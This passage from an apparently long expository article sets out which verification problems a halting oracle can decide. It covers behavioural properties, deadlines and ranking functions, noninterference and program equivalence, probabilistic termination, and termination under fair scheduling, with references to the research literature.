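If x halts on infinitely many inputs, g releases the whole list and accepts exactly the set A. If x halts on only finitely many, g eventually stops releasing members and accepts a finite subset of A. So g has the property in only one of the two cases, and a verifier that could decide the property could also decide whether x halts on infinitely many inputs.

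"Accepts every input" fails the test because the set of all inputs has the property and no finite set does. "Accepts every even number" fails in the same way, with the even numbers as A, and so does "accepts the same inputs as q" whenever q accepts infinitely many. "Accepts only finitely many inputs" fails in the reverse direction, because finite sets have the property but their infinite supersets do not. Relaxing the requirement to "accepts all but finitely many inputs" does not help, since no finite set has that property. The relaxed requirement has an extra alternation of quantifiers, because there must be a bound such that for every input above it there is a step at which p accepts.

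The construction also works for visible actions. If g releases the actions of an infinite run one at a time, each of its finite parts is a beginning of that run followed by no further actions. This gives another proof that K cannot decide recurrence.

A property that passes the test may still be undecidable with K. One example is the property that the smallest number p accepts is the code of a program that answers every input. It passes the test because it depends only on a finite part of the accepted set, the smallest member. But for any program r, we can write a program that accepts only the code of r. Deciding whether that program has the property would mean deciding whether r answers every input, which is impossible with K.

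### Deciding without a fixed number of queries

K decides finite combinations of Σ1 questions, but also some questions that no such combination expresses, such as whether the smallest input on which p halts is even. The verifier first queries K on whether p halts on any input. If it does not, the answer is no. If it does, the verifier queries K on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds one on which p halts. This search always ends, but the number of queries depends on p.

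No method can work for every program with at most k queries, however large k is. Suppose one did. An ordinary program could imitate it without K by running each queried program and assuming that it never halts unless it does. When a queried program halts, the imitation corrects that answer and reruns the method from there. Write 0 for "never halts" and 1 for "halts", so that the k answers form a binary number. Each correction changes a 0 to a 1 and affects only the digits after it, so the number rises every time. The imitation therefore makes at most 2^k − 1 corrections, after which it has the right answers and reaches the method's true verdict.

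Now let p, on any input n, run this imitation on p's own text and halt when the turn of n comes. At first p halts on no input, so the correct verdict is no. Whenever the imitation reaches the currently correct verdict, p halts on one more input, starting with 2^k, which is even, and continuing downwards with 2^k − 1 and so on. Each new halting input reverses the correct verdict, so the imitation needs another correction before it can be right again. It runs out of corrections before p runs out of inputs, so the method's final verdict about p is wrong.

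A program with K can decide a question exactly when some ordinary program can keep guessing the answer, change its guess only finitely often, and end with the right one. If a program with K decides the question, its imitation is such a guesser. Conversely, given a guesser, a verifier with K can ask whether the guess ever changes after step s, for s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, until K answers no. The guess at step s is then right. When the question is whether a program responds on every input, every guesser fails for some program, because it either keeps changing its guess forever or settles on the wrong answer.

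Slides by Yamaleev describe Ershov's finer classification of the Δ2 questions. Each finite level has a fixed bound on the number of changes, and together these levels contain exactly the finite combinations of Σ1 questions. The question about the smallest halting input lies above all the finite levels, because the number of changes is finite for each program but no single bound works for every program.

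### Behavioural properties beyond Rice's theorem

The proof of Rice's theorem shows that a device that can decide even one nontrivial behavioural property can also decide halting. So every such property that the halting oracle can decide is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

In *Index sets in O'*, the logician Louise Hay (1973) compared properties by a stricter standard. Under this standard, an ordinary program must translate each question about one property into a single question about the other, and it must translate different programs to different programs. Hay proved that every countable partial order appears among the properties of any given strength, provided that some nontrivial property has that strength. For K, this means that some properties it decides cannot be translated into each other in either direction under the stricter standard, although a verifier that can ask several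 questions and combine the answers could use either property in place of the other. Hay also proved that each property has an immediate successor, a harder property with nothing in between.

Hay (1973), in *The Class of Recursively Enumerable Subsets of a Recursively Enumerable Set*, also studied the requirement that a program accept only members of a given set. If an ordinary program can decide membership of the set, accepting a non-member is a recognisable bad event, so K can decide whether a program meets the requirement. Hay considered sets for which a program can only confirm membership, and determined exactly which degrees of difficulty the requirement can then have.

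K cannot decide some of these prohibitions. Suppose a program p approves other programs and must never approve one that runs forever. For any program r, we can write a p that approves the programs "run r on input 0", "run r on input 1" and so on. This p obeys the prohibition exactly if r halts on every input. So "never approve a program that runs forever" is as hard to decide as whether a program always eventually responds, even though it is worded like a safety requirement.

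Rice also conjectured which behavioural properties an ordinary program can confirm, and McNaughton, Shapiro and Myhill proved the conjecture. A property of accepted sets is confirmable if and only if some program can list finite sets such that an accepted set has the property exactly when it contains at least one of them. For example, "accepts 0, or accepts both 3 and 5" is confirmable, using the finite sets {0} and {3, 5}.

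Hay studied how these theorems change when two programs determine a set. For example, a filter might permit a request if program A accepts it and program B does not. She proved that, for such pairs, no nontrivial property of the permitted set is even confirmable. An observer who sees A accept request 0 cannot conclude that the filter permits it, because B may still accept it later. Two queries to K, one about A and one about B, settle whether the filter permits request 0. Hay showed that, apart from a property no filter has, the properties expressible as one Σ1 question together with the negation of another are exactly those of the form "permits every request on this finite list".

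Johnson extended this to longer chains, in which a third program can overrule the veto, a fourth the third, and so on. She proved that for a chain of three or more programs, the only nontrivial properties that stay at the chain's own level of Ershov's classification have the form "permits request a", for one fixed request a. K can still decide whether the chain permits both of two particular requests, but that question belongs to a higher level.

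For ordinary programs, the behavioural properties that K decides through a finite combination of Σ1 questions cannot all be described as finite combinations of confirmable behavioural properties. Grassin (1974), in *Index sets in Ershov's hierarchy*, studied finite combinations of confirmable properties and related their difficulty to the length of the shortest combination. According to Hay and Johnson (1979), in *Extensional Characterization of Index Sets*, Grassin also showed that every behavioural property K decides in this way is a finite combination of properties that finite parts of the accepted set can establish, but left open whether a program could always list those finite parts. Hay and Johnson proved that a program cannot always list them, although they found that a similar description does hold for the pairs and longer chains.

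### Setting a deadline

K can decide whether a program always responds if the requirement states a deadline. Suppose p must answer every input n within T(n) steps, where T is a formula such as 1,000n² + 1,000. An ordinary program can check whether p meets the deadline on a given n by running it for T(n) steps. The only unbounded quantifier left is "for all n", so the question is Π1, and K decides it with one query. Lamport makes the same point about a program that must finish within a billion years, which is a safety requirement because the first billion years of a run are enough to show a violation.

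Pérez-Acle considers deadlines for a fixed, finite number of inputs. An ordinary program can check these deadlines by running p on each input. With K, a program can also check deadlines for infinitely many inputs at once.

The check rejects a program that answers every input but sometimes takes longer than T allows. If a program p answers every input, its own running time is a suitable deadline, which we can compute for each n by running p on n and counting the steps. But a verifier that accepted any program as a definition of T would first have to check that this program produces a value for every n, which is the original problem.

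If the verifier instead tries a list of deadlines known to be computable, generated by an ordinary program, the list will miss at least one program that answers every input. If such a list covered them all, a verifier with K could check each deadline with one query and eventually confirm every program that answers every input, which we have already seen is impossible.

K cannot decide whether p always answers within some polynomial deadline, such as n² + 2 or n^10 + 10. If p does, K can confirm it by trying n^k + k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. To see why K cannot decide the question in general, take any program x and write a program that, on input n, spends n rounds counting inputs on which x halts, then idles for n^c steps, where c is the count, and answers. If x halts on only finitely many inputs, c stops growing and the running time is polynomial. Otherwise c grows without limit, and the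 program eventually exceeds every polynomial deadline. Deciding whether the new program meets a polynomial deadline would therefore decide whether x halts on only finitely many inputs, which K cannot do.

Some writers consider a guarantee without a deadline useless anyway. *Observations on the Halting Problem* (2016) describes software sold with a guarantee that every execution terminates, or the buyer gets a million times the price back. The buyer can never claim the money, because the vendor can always reply that the run needs more time. The textbook exercise solution *termination* quotes the textbook's view that specifying termination without a practical time bound is "worthless", because we cannot observe nontermination.

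K would remove part of this objection. A buyer with K could find out immediately whether the program will ever stop on any given input, and claim the money if it won't. But the guarantee would still be of little use to a buyer whose program stops after a billion years, because the vendor would have kept the promise.

Lamport instead answers the objection by arguing that it is valuable to learn that a liveness property fails, because a program that never terminates will not terminate within a billion years either. Understanding why such a property holds can also help an engineer judge whether the program is fast enough. He thinks modeling time explicitly is not worth the effort in most applications, and treats checking liveness as a compromise between checking only safety and checking exact timing.

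A verifier with K can check that a program always responds by a deadline more easily than that it always eventually responds. If users need an answer within a known time, as with a car's brakes, it does not matter that K cannot decide the open-ended requirement. This limitation matters more for a mathematical search or a general-purpose library, where nobody can set a deadline in advance that suits every legitimate use.

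### Checking a ranking function

Programmers usually prove that a loop ends by finding a ranking function, a measure of the program's state that falls at each step and cannot fall forever. *Yet another note about termination* argues that every proof that a repetition terminates needs such an argument. Manna and Pnueli describe the corresponding method for liveness in general, in which the measure represents how far the program is from the event that must eventually happen.

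Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor of two numbers a and b is a simple example. It repeatedly replaces a with b and b with the remainder of the old a divided by the old b, and stops when b is 0. The value of b is a ranking function for the loop, because a remainder is always smaller than the divisor.

K can check any proposed ranking function that is computable in every state. The bad event is a step at which p has not yet answered and the function's value does not fall. One query decides whether this ever happens on any input. If it never does, p answers every input.

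If the measure is always a non-negative whole number, a successful check also limits how long p can take to respond. A measure that starts at 500 can fall at most 500 times, so p must respond within about 500 steps.

Other measures prove termination without giving a deadline at the start. Suppose a loop keeps two whole numbers, i and j. If j is above 0, the loop lowers it by one. If j is 0 and i is above 0, it lowers i by one and reads a new value for j from the user. It stops when both are 0. We can use the pair (i, j) as the measure, and count it as falling if i falls, or if i stays the same and j falls. The pair cannot keep falling forever, so the loop ends, provided the user supplies each number. But the starting values don't limit the number of steps, because the user may type arbitrarily large numbers. K can check this measure in the same way, because an ordinary program can tell whether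 a pair has fallen.

Someone still has to propose the measure and know that its values cannot fall forever. If K rejects a measure, p may still answer every input, and a different measure might prove it. A verifier with K can try one measure after another and confirm response when one passes. But as with deadlines, no program can list enough sound measures to cover every program that answers every input. If one could, K could confirm response in general.

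Some proof systems for liveness are nonetheless complete in a limited sense. *Syntax Directed Analysis of Liveness Properties of While Programs* (Apt and Delporte-Gallet, 1986) gives one for programs built from assignments, conditionals and "while" loops. Each statement in the system means that if a program reaches one point with a certain condition true, it will eventually reach another point with a second condition true. One first proves simple safety properties, then uses them as axioms in the proofs of liveness.

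In one of their examples, the instruction S adds 2 to x. The statement "if x is 0 just before S, then eventually x is 5 just after S" is false for S alone, but true when x starts at 0 and a loop runs S and then adds 1 to x as long as x is below 10. The first pass raises x to 2 and then to 3, and on the second pass S raises it to 5.

Apt and Delporte-Gallet prove that their system can derive every true statement of this kind if it can use every true statement of arithmetic as an assumption. This is consistent with the limits on K, because true statements of arithmetic occur at every level of the arithmetical hierarchy and K can identify only those of the simplest forms.

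## Secrecy, equivalence and probability

A single run in which a program overwrites the boot sector is enough to show that it has broken the prohibition. Some other requirements can't be judged from a single run, because whether a program keeps a secret, matches an earlier version of itself or carries an acceptable risk depends on how several possible runs compare. K decides some of these requirements but not others, and a small change in a requirement's wording can affect whether K decides it.

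### Secrecy as a comparison of runs

*Hypercontracts* (2021) considers a component that receives a public bit and a secret bit and outputs one bit, which may depend only on the public bit. A component that copies the public bit to its output meets this requirement and one that copies the secret bit violates it, but both can produce the run in which all three bits are 1. That run alone therefore doesn't show whether a component meets the requirement. Showing a leak takes two runs with the same public bit and different outputs.

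The usual formal requirement for secrecy is noninterference. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) states that a deterministic program satisfies it if any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs. Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of acceptable runs. Such a set cannot express noninterference, because no single run violates it.

Pérez-Acle studies a program whose secret is a single bit. The program publishes values one after another, perhaps forever. The secret stays hidden if the complete sequence is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. An observer sees the values and their order but not their timing, and cannot tell a run that has stopped from one that is still running without publishing anything.

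Whether a program keeps its secret in this sense is a Π2 question. For every value that one run publishes by step t, there must be a step u by which the other run has published the same value at the same position. The condition applies in both directions, so the two sequences must also have the same length.

To show that the question is Π2-complete, Pérez-Acle reduces to it the problem of whether a program r halts on every input. Given r, he writes a program c. If the secret is 0, c publishes zeros forever. If the secret is 1, c runs r on input 0, then on input 1 and so on, publishing only a single 0 each time r halts. If r halts on every input, c publishes endless zeros either way. If 37 is the first input on which r doesn't halt, c stops after 37 zeros when the secret is 1 but continues when it is 0. So c keeps its secret exactly if r halts on every input. K cannot decide whether r does,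 so it cannot decide whether c keeps its secret, but K′ can decide both.

A verifier with K can still confirm every leak. For each position in turn, it queries K to learn whether each of the two runs ever publishes a value there. If only one does, the program leaks. If both do, the verifier runs them and compares the values. If neither does, both sequences have ended without a difference, so the program does not leak. This procedure gives an answer for every program except those that publish the same endless sequence in both runs.

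Pérez-Acle found the same exception in an experiment on 2.2 million short random programs. His test ran each program with both secrets for a fixed number of steps and rejected it if the published sequences differed at the cut-off. From 64 steps upwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of secret-keeping programs, depending on program length, and longer tests did not reduce this share. At 1,024 steps it wrongly rejected 5,433 programs. Each of these published the same endless sequence with both secrets but at different speeds, so one run was ahead at the cut-off. The test made no errors on the 305,340 secret-keeping programs whose two runs both halted by the cut-off.

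Even a program that publishes at most one value can be too hard for K if its secret can be any whole number. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if its secret is 0, and otherwise subtracts 1 from the secret, runs r on the result and publishes 0 if r answers. This program keeps its secret if and only if r answers every input.

### When one run falls silent

K can decide a weaker requirement, that the two runs never publish different values at the same position. The verifier writes a search that runs the program with both secrets side by side and halts if it finds such a difference. The requirement holds exactly when the search never halts, so it is Π1 and one query decides it. With many possible secrets and public inputs, the search tries every pair of secrets with every public input in rounds, and one query is still enough. The programs that Pérez-Acle's test wrongly rejected all meet this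 requirement, because the requirement ignores positions that only one run has reached.

This weaker requirement is well known in computer security. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues, in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, define it by what an observer learns. The observer may learn that there is a next output, but must learn nothing more from its value. They prove that for deterministic programs this is equivalent to requiring that no two outputs at the same position ever differ.

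The requirement permits leaks in which one run publishes fewer values than another. A program that publishes 0 if its secret is 0 and nothing if its secret is 1 meets the requirement, because there is no second value to compare with the 0. Askarov and colleagues give a more serious example, a program that publishes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to its secret, then loops forever without publishing anything more. Every run publishes the start of the same sequence, so outputs at the same position never differ, but the last number published is the secret.

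Such silences leak at most one bit if the program produces a single result when it finishes, since the observer learns only whether a result appears. Writers on the subject had often claimed this limit without that condition, but the counting program leaks the entire secret. Askarov and colleagues report that established analysis tools such as Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner would accept that program.

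The leak is slow, however. They prove that a program meeting the weaker requirement can do no better than this brute-force count, so it cannot reliably reveal its secret in time polynomial in the secret's length in bits. A program that publishes a billion numbers per second can count through all 32-bit secrets in about four seconds, but would need about 10^22 years for all 128-bit secrets. The requirement that K can decide therefore gives useful protection to a randomly chosen cryptographic key and almost none to a four-digit PIN.

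The terminology is confusing. Pérez-Acle calls his model termination-insensitive because his observer cannot tell a stopped run from a silent one, yet his requirement rejects the counting program. Askarov and colleagues point out that writers sometimes conflate what the observer can see with what the requirement permits. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) uses newer names that better suit programs with continuing output. Progress-sensitive requirements forbid a program from revealing anything by falling silent, and progress-insensitive ones allow it.

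K can also decide a stricter requirement that does rule out silence. Whenever one run publishes a value, the other must publish the same value at the same position within 1,000 further steps. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, so one query is enough. But this requirement rejects a program whose two runs publish the same endless sequence with a delay between them that grows without limit.

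### Checking a rewritten function

The same gap appears when a verifier compares two programs. Hillel Wayne's newsletter Computer Things describes a programmer reviewing a change to unfamiliar code, where someone has rewritten a function f as g. The programmer wants to know whether f and g give the same output on every input, which the newsletter calls "trivial" with a halting detector. The programmer writes a search that compares f and g on each input in turn and halts at the first difference, then uses the detector to check whether the search halts.

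This is correct if f and g return a value on every input, because each comparison then finishes and the search eventually reaches any difference. Equivalence is a Π1 question for such functions, and K decides it with one query.

The method can fail if the functions may run forever. Suppose that f and g both loop forever on input 5 and return different values on input 6. The search never gets past input 5, so it never halts, and the programmer wrongly concludes that f and g are equivalent. Running the comparisons in rounds fixes this, and K can then decide whether f and g ever return different values on the same input. But the repaired method still accepts a new version that loops forever where the old one returned a value.

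No other method using K closes this gap. Let f return 0 on every input, and let g run some program r on its input, discard the result and then return 0. f and g are equivalent exactly if r halts on every input, which K cannot decide. The newsletter uses a similar pair to show that no ordinary program can decide equivalence, but there g runs a program on one fixed input rather than on g's own input, and K could decide that case.

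Equivalence is no harder than Π2, because it requires that whenever one function returns a value within t steps, the other returns the same value within some number u of steps. It is therefore Π2-complete.

So the claim that a halting oracle makes program comparison trivial holds only if both versions always return. Knowing that the old version does is not enough, since the problem arises in the example even though f returns at once. The programmer must also know that the new version always returns, which K cannot decide in general.

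The claim also holds for functions with finitely many possible inputs. A function of one 64-bit number has 2^64 possible inputs, so comparing two such functions involves 2^65 runs. The verifier needs only 66 queries to find which of these runs return, using the counting method used earlier to classify 1,000 programs with ten queries. It can then compare the results.

*HyperQB* (2021), which describes a tool for checking requirements that relate several runs, includes the requirement that two programs agree on whether they stop. Watching the programs for a finite time can never refute this, but K can decide it for a single input with two queries, one about each program.

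Programs that produce endless sequences raise the same difficulty. Roşu, in *Equality of Streams is a Π⁰₂-Complete Problem*, considers sequences of bits defined by finitely many equations. For example, equations can define a sequence of zeros, a sequence of ones and a sequence that alternates between them. Interleaving the zeros with the ones gives the alternating sequence, because the first two bits agree and removing them leaves the same two sequences to compare, so no difference can ever appear.

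Roşu proves that no procedure confirms every true equality between such sequences, and that none confirms every true inequality. Inequality can be impossible to confirm because the calculation of a bit where the sequences differ may never finish. If both sequences come from programs that are guaranteed to produce every bit, an ordinary program can find any difference, so one query to K decides equality.

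### Limits on risk

A program that tosses coins can behave differently each time it runs on the same input. A requirement on it may limit the chance of a bad event without ruling the event out. One run in which the safe opens does not show whether the chance of that was one in two or one in a billion.

For any n, an ordinary program can run the coin-tossing program for n steps on every sequence of n tosses and calculate the chance that the safe opens within n steps. This chance never falls as n grows, and it approaches the true chance that the safe ever opens. If the true chance is above a limit q, the calculated chance exceeds q for some n, so "the chance is at most q" means that the calculated chance is at most q for all n. This is a Π1 question, and K decides it with one query for any fraction q.

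K also lets the verifier calculate the true chance to any precision. The verifier asks whether the chance is at most 1/2, then whether it is at most 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries determine the chance to within 1/1,024. An ordinary program can only raise a lower estimate of the chance, and in general it cannot determine how much further that estimate will rise.

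K cannot always decide whether the chance is strictly below q. In *On the Hardness of Almost–Sure Termination*, Kaminski and Katoen (2015) consider the expected value of a variable when a program finishes. They prove that deciding whether this value is above q is Σ1-complete, deciding whether it is strictly below q is Σ2-complete, and deciding whether it is exactly q is Π2-complete. If the program sets the variable to 1 when the bad event happens and to 0 otherwise, and then stops, the expected value is the chance of the event.

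A program based on one of their proofs shows how this happens. It tosses a fair coin until it gets heads and lets i be the number of tails before that, so i is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, 2 with probability 1/8 and so on. It then runs another program, r, on input i. If r returns an answer, the first program opens the safe and stops.

Suppose r answers every input except 3, which the program picks with chance 1/16. The safe then opens with chance 15/16. The verifier asks K whether this chance is at most 1/2, at most 3/4 and at most 7/8, and the answer is no each time. The answer for 15/16 is yes. Six more queries show that the chance is above 959/1,024 and at most 960/1,024, which equals 15/16.

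Suppose r fails only on input 20. The chance that the safe opens is then 1 − 1/2,097,152, and a verifier that tries the limits 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on gets its first yes at the 21st query. If r answers every input, the chance is exactly 1 and the verifier never gets a yes. Deciding whether the chance is strictly below 1 would mean deciding whether r fails on some input, which K cannot do.

The difficulty can arise at any limit. Suppose a program enters this routine with probability 1/1,000 and otherwise does nothing. The probability that the safe opens is then exactly 1/1,000 if r answers every input, and smaller if it doesn't. In either case, one query establishes that the probability is at most 1/1,000.

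In his lecture slides *Hardness of Weakest Precondition Reasoning*, Katoen (2018) sums up the classification by calling checking upper bounds "more undecidable" than the halting problem. This applies to strict upper bounds, and K can still be used to enforce a non-strict limit on risk. A regulator who wants the chance to be strictly below 1/1,000 can instead require it to be at most 0.999/1,000, which K can decide. The change rejects only programs whose risk falls between the two figures.

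### Answering with probability 1

Coin tosses also affect what it means for a program to respond. A program that tosses a coin until it gets heads could get tails forever, but the probability of this is zero. Rejecting the program for that reason would be unreasonable, so the usual requirement is that a program stop with probability 1. A stronger requirement is that its expected running time, the average over all possible tosses, be finite.

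*Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2023) explains that a simple random walk meets only the first requirement. If a counter starts at 1, goes up or down by one with equal chance at each step, and stops at 0, it reaches 0 with probability 1. But very long walks are common enough to make the expected time infinite.

The table shows the level of each requirement. The first and last rows are Kaminski and Katoen's results, and the middle row follows from their definition of expected time.

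| Requirement | On one input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Stops with probability 1 | Π2 | Π2 |
| Expected time at most a stated limit | Π1 | Π1 |
| Finite expected time | Σ2 | Π3 |

By definition, K settles whether an ordinary program stops on a given input. For a program with coin tosses, deciding whether it stops with probability 1 on a given input is Π2-complete. The program that opens the safe is again an example. It uses coin tosses to choose an input for r, so it stops with probability 1 exactly if r answers every input. Deciding whether a program stops with probability 1 on every input is no harder. Stopping with probability 1 already means that the chance of stopping comes within every margin of 1, and "for every input" and "for every margin" combine into a single "for all".

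Expected time is the sum, over all k, of the chance that the program is still running after k steps. An ordinary program can calculate any finite part of this sum. A limit on the expected time, such as 1,000 steps, holds if no finite part exceeds it, and K can decide this with one query. To confirm that the expected time is finite, a verifier with K can try the limits 1, 2, 3 and so on until one holds. If the expected time is infinite, the search never ends.

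To prove that K cannot decide whether the expected time is finite, Kaminski and Katoen write a program that simulates r on input 0, then on input 1 and so on, one step at a time. After each step, the program tosses a coin and stops if it lands heads. Whenever r halts on an input, the program idles for 2^x steps, where x is the number of tosses so far. For example, the program has a 1/1,024 chance of getting through ten tosses, and if r then halts on an input, the program idles for 1,024 steps, which adds exactly one step to the expected time. Every other idle period also adds one step, so the expected time is infinite if r halts on every input. If r never halts on some input, there are only finitely many idle periods, and the expected time is finite.

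Kaminski and Katoen call this result counterintuitive, because it turns every program that fails on some input into one that stops quickly on average. It also means that a verifier with K can confirm that a program's expected time is finite, or that its probability of stopping is below 1. The verifier cannot, in general, confirm that the expected time is infinite or that the program stops with probability 1.

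If the user chooses the input at which the program starts its simulations, the program's expected running time is finite for every choice if and only if r gets stuck on infinitely many inputs. Whether r does so is a Π3-complete question, so even K′ is not enough to decide it.

### Coins and choices together

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana extended the classification to programs that combine coin tosses with choices made by a scheduler, which picks one of two ways to continue at certain points. The scheduler can base its choices on everything that has happened so far, and the requirement must hold for every strategy it might use. Such a program can represent software that runs alongside users or other processes that behave unpredictably.

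K can still enforce a limit on risk for these programs. The scheduler can combine its choices in only finitely many ways in the first n steps, so an ordinary program can calculate the highest chance, across all strategies, of a bad event within n steps. If this figure is at most q for every n, the chance of a bad event ever happening is at most q under every strategy.

Deciding whether a program stops with probability 1 under every strategy also remains Π2-complete. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana, 2024) gave the first proof method that covers every program with this property, provided one may assume all true statements of arithmetic. The method uses two measures of the program's state. One shows that some path to the end always remains open, and the other can grow without limit but never rises on average. In the random walk, the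 counter can serve as both, since it is always a finite distance from 0 and is equally likely to go up or down. If someone proposes a computable measure of the second type, one query to K is enough to check that it never rises on average in any reachable state.

Choices make the greatest difference to expected time. For example, suppose a program has a loop that the scheduler may leave after any round. In each round, the program stops with probability 1/2 and otherwise multiplies a counter, which starts at 1, by four. When the scheduler leaves the loop, the program counts down to zero and stops. If the strategy is to leave after ten rounds, the program gets that far with probability 1/1,024 and then takes about a million steps, which adds about 1,024 steps to the expected time. Leaving after twenty rounds adds about a million. The expected time is finite under every strategy, even one that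 never leaves the loop, but no single bound holds for all strategies.

If one limit must hold for all strategies, the question is Σ2-complete, and K can confirm that a program meets this requirement by trying larger and larger limits. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana show that the question is far harder if each strategy may have its own limit. The scheduler can select any whole number by staying in a loop for a chosen number of rounds, and it can select an endless sequence of numbers by doing this repeatedly. They write programs that check the sequence as it grows and idle after each selection for long enough to add at least one step to the expected time, however unlikely the run has become. The expected time is then infinite under some strategy exactly if some endless sequence passes every check.

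Ruling this out requires considering all infinite sequences of numbers, which are too many for any program to list. Questions of this form make up the class Π¹₁, and the requirement that the expected time be finite under every strategy is complete for that class. K cannot decide it, and neither can K′ or any oracle reached by repeating the step from K to K′ finitely many times.

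## Fair scheduling and unbounded choice

Questions in the class Π¹₁ also arise for programs without coin tosses if a scheduler chooses the order in which processes run and we assume the scheduler is fair.

A program is nondeterministic if its text and input do not determine every step. At each undetermined step, a scheduler, a user or another process chooses among the options. For example, when two processes share a processor, the operating system decides which runs next. The program can therefore have many runs on the same input, and these runs form a tree that branches at every choice.

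The choices make little difference to prohibitions. Any violation still happens after finitely many choices, so "no run ever has a bad event" is still Π1, and K decides it by the same method as for deadlocks. This works even if a step has infinitely many options, because a program can list all finite sequences of whole numbers.

### When every run must end

The requirement that every run end is more sensitive to the number of options. Suppose the input is fixed and the program has only finitely many options at each step. If every run ends, then by König's lemma there is a single number n such that all runs end within n steps.

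To prove this, suppose no such n exists, so the program has arbitrarily long runs. The first choice has finitely many options. If each option had its own limit on the length of runs, the largest of these would be a limit for all runs, so at least one option must lead to arbitrarily long runs. Take such an option and apply the same reasoning to the next choice. Continuing this way produces a run that never ends.

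"Every run ends" therefore means there is an n such that all runs end within n steps. An ordinary program can check any given n by trying every combination of choices, at most 2^n if each step has two options. The question is therefore Σ1, and one query to K decides it, as for a deterministic program.

### Infinitely many options

In *Countable Nondeterminism and Random Assignment*, Apt and Plotkin study programs with the instruction "x := ?", which always finishes and sets x to an arbitrary whole number. A program that executes this instruction and then counts down from x to 0 halts on every run, but no fixed number of steps is enough for all runs. König's lemma does not apply because the first step has infinitely many possible outcomes.

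With this instruction, even K′ cannot decide whether every run ends. For any ordinary program r, we can write a program that builds a list of inputs. In each round, it executes x := ?, skips x inputs and adds the next one to the list. It then runs r for one more step on every input on the list, and stops if r halts on any of them. The program can run forever only if it lists infinitely many inputs and r halts on none of them. So every run ends if and only if r runs forever on only finitely many inputs, which K′ cannot decide.

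The same idea works for statements with more alternations. Suppose the negation of a statement has the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d such that R(a, b, c, d)". We write a program whose choices supply a b for each a, and a d for each a and c. The program checks more combinations as the choices come in, and it stops if R ever fails. It has an endless run exactly if the negation is true, so every run ends exactly if the original statement is true.

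Every question in the arithmetical hierarchy therefore translates into a question about whether every run of some program ends. Each oracle in the sequence K, K′, K″ and so on decides only questions up to some level of the hierarchy. None of them can decide whether every run of any given program ends, because it could then decide questions at every level.

Apt and Plotkin prove that the question is Π¹₁-complete, restating an earlier result by Chandra. Any Π¹₁ question can be written as "Does every infinite sequence of numbers have a finite beginning with a certain checkable feature?" The corresponding program chooses one number after another and stops when the numbers so far have the feature. Apt and Plotkin note that the problem is harder than determining which statements of arithmetic are true. Even an oracle for arithmetical truth, which is stronger than every oracle in the sequence of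 oracles, would therefore not be enough.

### Fairness as a source of unbounded choice

Letting a program choose among infinitely many numbers in one step is less artificial than it may seem, because the usual assumption about schedulers has the same effect. Apt and Plotkin illustrate this with a short program that we can describe as two processes. A flag starts raised, and a counter x starts at 0. While the flag is up, process A adds 1 to x whenever it gets a turn. Process B lowers the flag, and the program then stops.

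The program runs forever if the scheduler gives every turn to A, but stops if B ever gets a turn. Fairness is the assumption that the scheduler eventually gives a turn to any process that keeps being ready to run. Since B is ready from the start, every fair run ends. Programs like this prompted Lehmann, Pnueli and Stavi, in *Impartiality, Justice and Fairness*, to develop methods for proving that a program terminates when only its fair runs are certain to end.

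Alur and Henzinger's *Finitary Fairness* distinguishes two versions of the assumption. Weak fairness guarantees that a process that stays ready will eventually run. Strong fairness extends this guarantee to a process that keeps becoming ready but doesn't stay ready, such as one waiting for a lock that other processes keep taking and releasing. Both versions have the same effect on the program with the flag, because B is ready at every step until the program stops.

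Fairness guarantees that B eventually gets a turn, but it doesn't limit how long that takes. B may run after three steps or after a billion, so x can be any whole number when the program stops. The two processes together have the same effect as x := ?, and we can replace that instruction with such a pair wherever it occurs in a program. Deciding whether every fair run ends is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether every run ends when a step can have infinitely many options.

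David Harel proved that fair termination, the problem of deciding whether every fair run of a program ends, is Π¹₁-complete, according to *On Computability of Logical Approaches to Branching-Time Property Verification of Programs* (Tsukada, 2020). So the halting oracle K cannot decide it, and neither can K′ or any other oracle in the sequence K, K′, K″, ….

Checking that a program ends on every fair run is no harder than checking that a program with unbounded choice ends on every run, because a fair scheduler can be built out of arbitrary choices. *Fairness for Dynamic Control*, by Hoenicke, Olderog and Podelski, describes a scheduler that assigns a whole number to each of n processes. At each turn it runs the ready process with the lowest number, resets that process's number to an arbitrary non-negative value, and subtracts 1 from the numbers of the other ready processes. If a process were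 ready infinitely often but ran only finitely often, its number would eventually fall without limit. But no number can fall below −n, so every run is fair. Every fair run is also possible, because each reset can match the number of times the scheduler will pass over the process before its next turn. A program therefore ends on every fair run if and only if the program combined with this scheduler ends on every run.

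The scheduler stops being fair if a program can keep creating processes. Hoenicke and colleagues construct a run in which newer processes overtake an old one forever, because the old process is ready only at every second step and its number falls more slowly. They repair the scheduler by lowering the numbers of all existing processes, whether or not they are ready.

Translating fairness into unbounded choice is also useful in practice. In *Fairness for Infinite-State Systems*, Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman use it in a tool that proves properties of programs under fairness, and demonstrate the tool on examples from device drivers. Harel's theorem means only that no such tool can succeed on every program.

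Fair runs may have no common limit on their length. *Restricted Chase Termination* (Carral, Gerlach and colleagues, 2025) corrected a mistake that came from overlooking this about the chase, a procedure that adds facts to a database until the database satisfies a given set of rules. The chase can apply the rules in different orders, but it must be fair, meaning that it eventually satisfies every rule that applies. In one of the paper's examples, the chase can use one rule to add new items any number of times before it applies a second rule, after which the first no longer applies.

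An earlier paper stated that an ordinary program can confirm that the chase always ends for a given database and set of rules. Carral and colleagues suspect that its authors had in mind a program that computes all the possible sequences in parallel and answers yes once all of them have ended. But the example has infinitely many sequences, of ever greater length, so that program would never answer. Carral and colleagues prove that the problem is Π¹₁-complete, and that replacing fairness with a different condition makes it easier.

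### Other requirements on fair runs

Assuming fair scheduling does not change how hard safety is to verify. Any finite initial part of a run can be extended to a fair run, because the scheduler can still give every neglected process its turns later. A bad event can therefore happen on a fair run if and only if it can happen on some run, and one query to K still decides whether it can.

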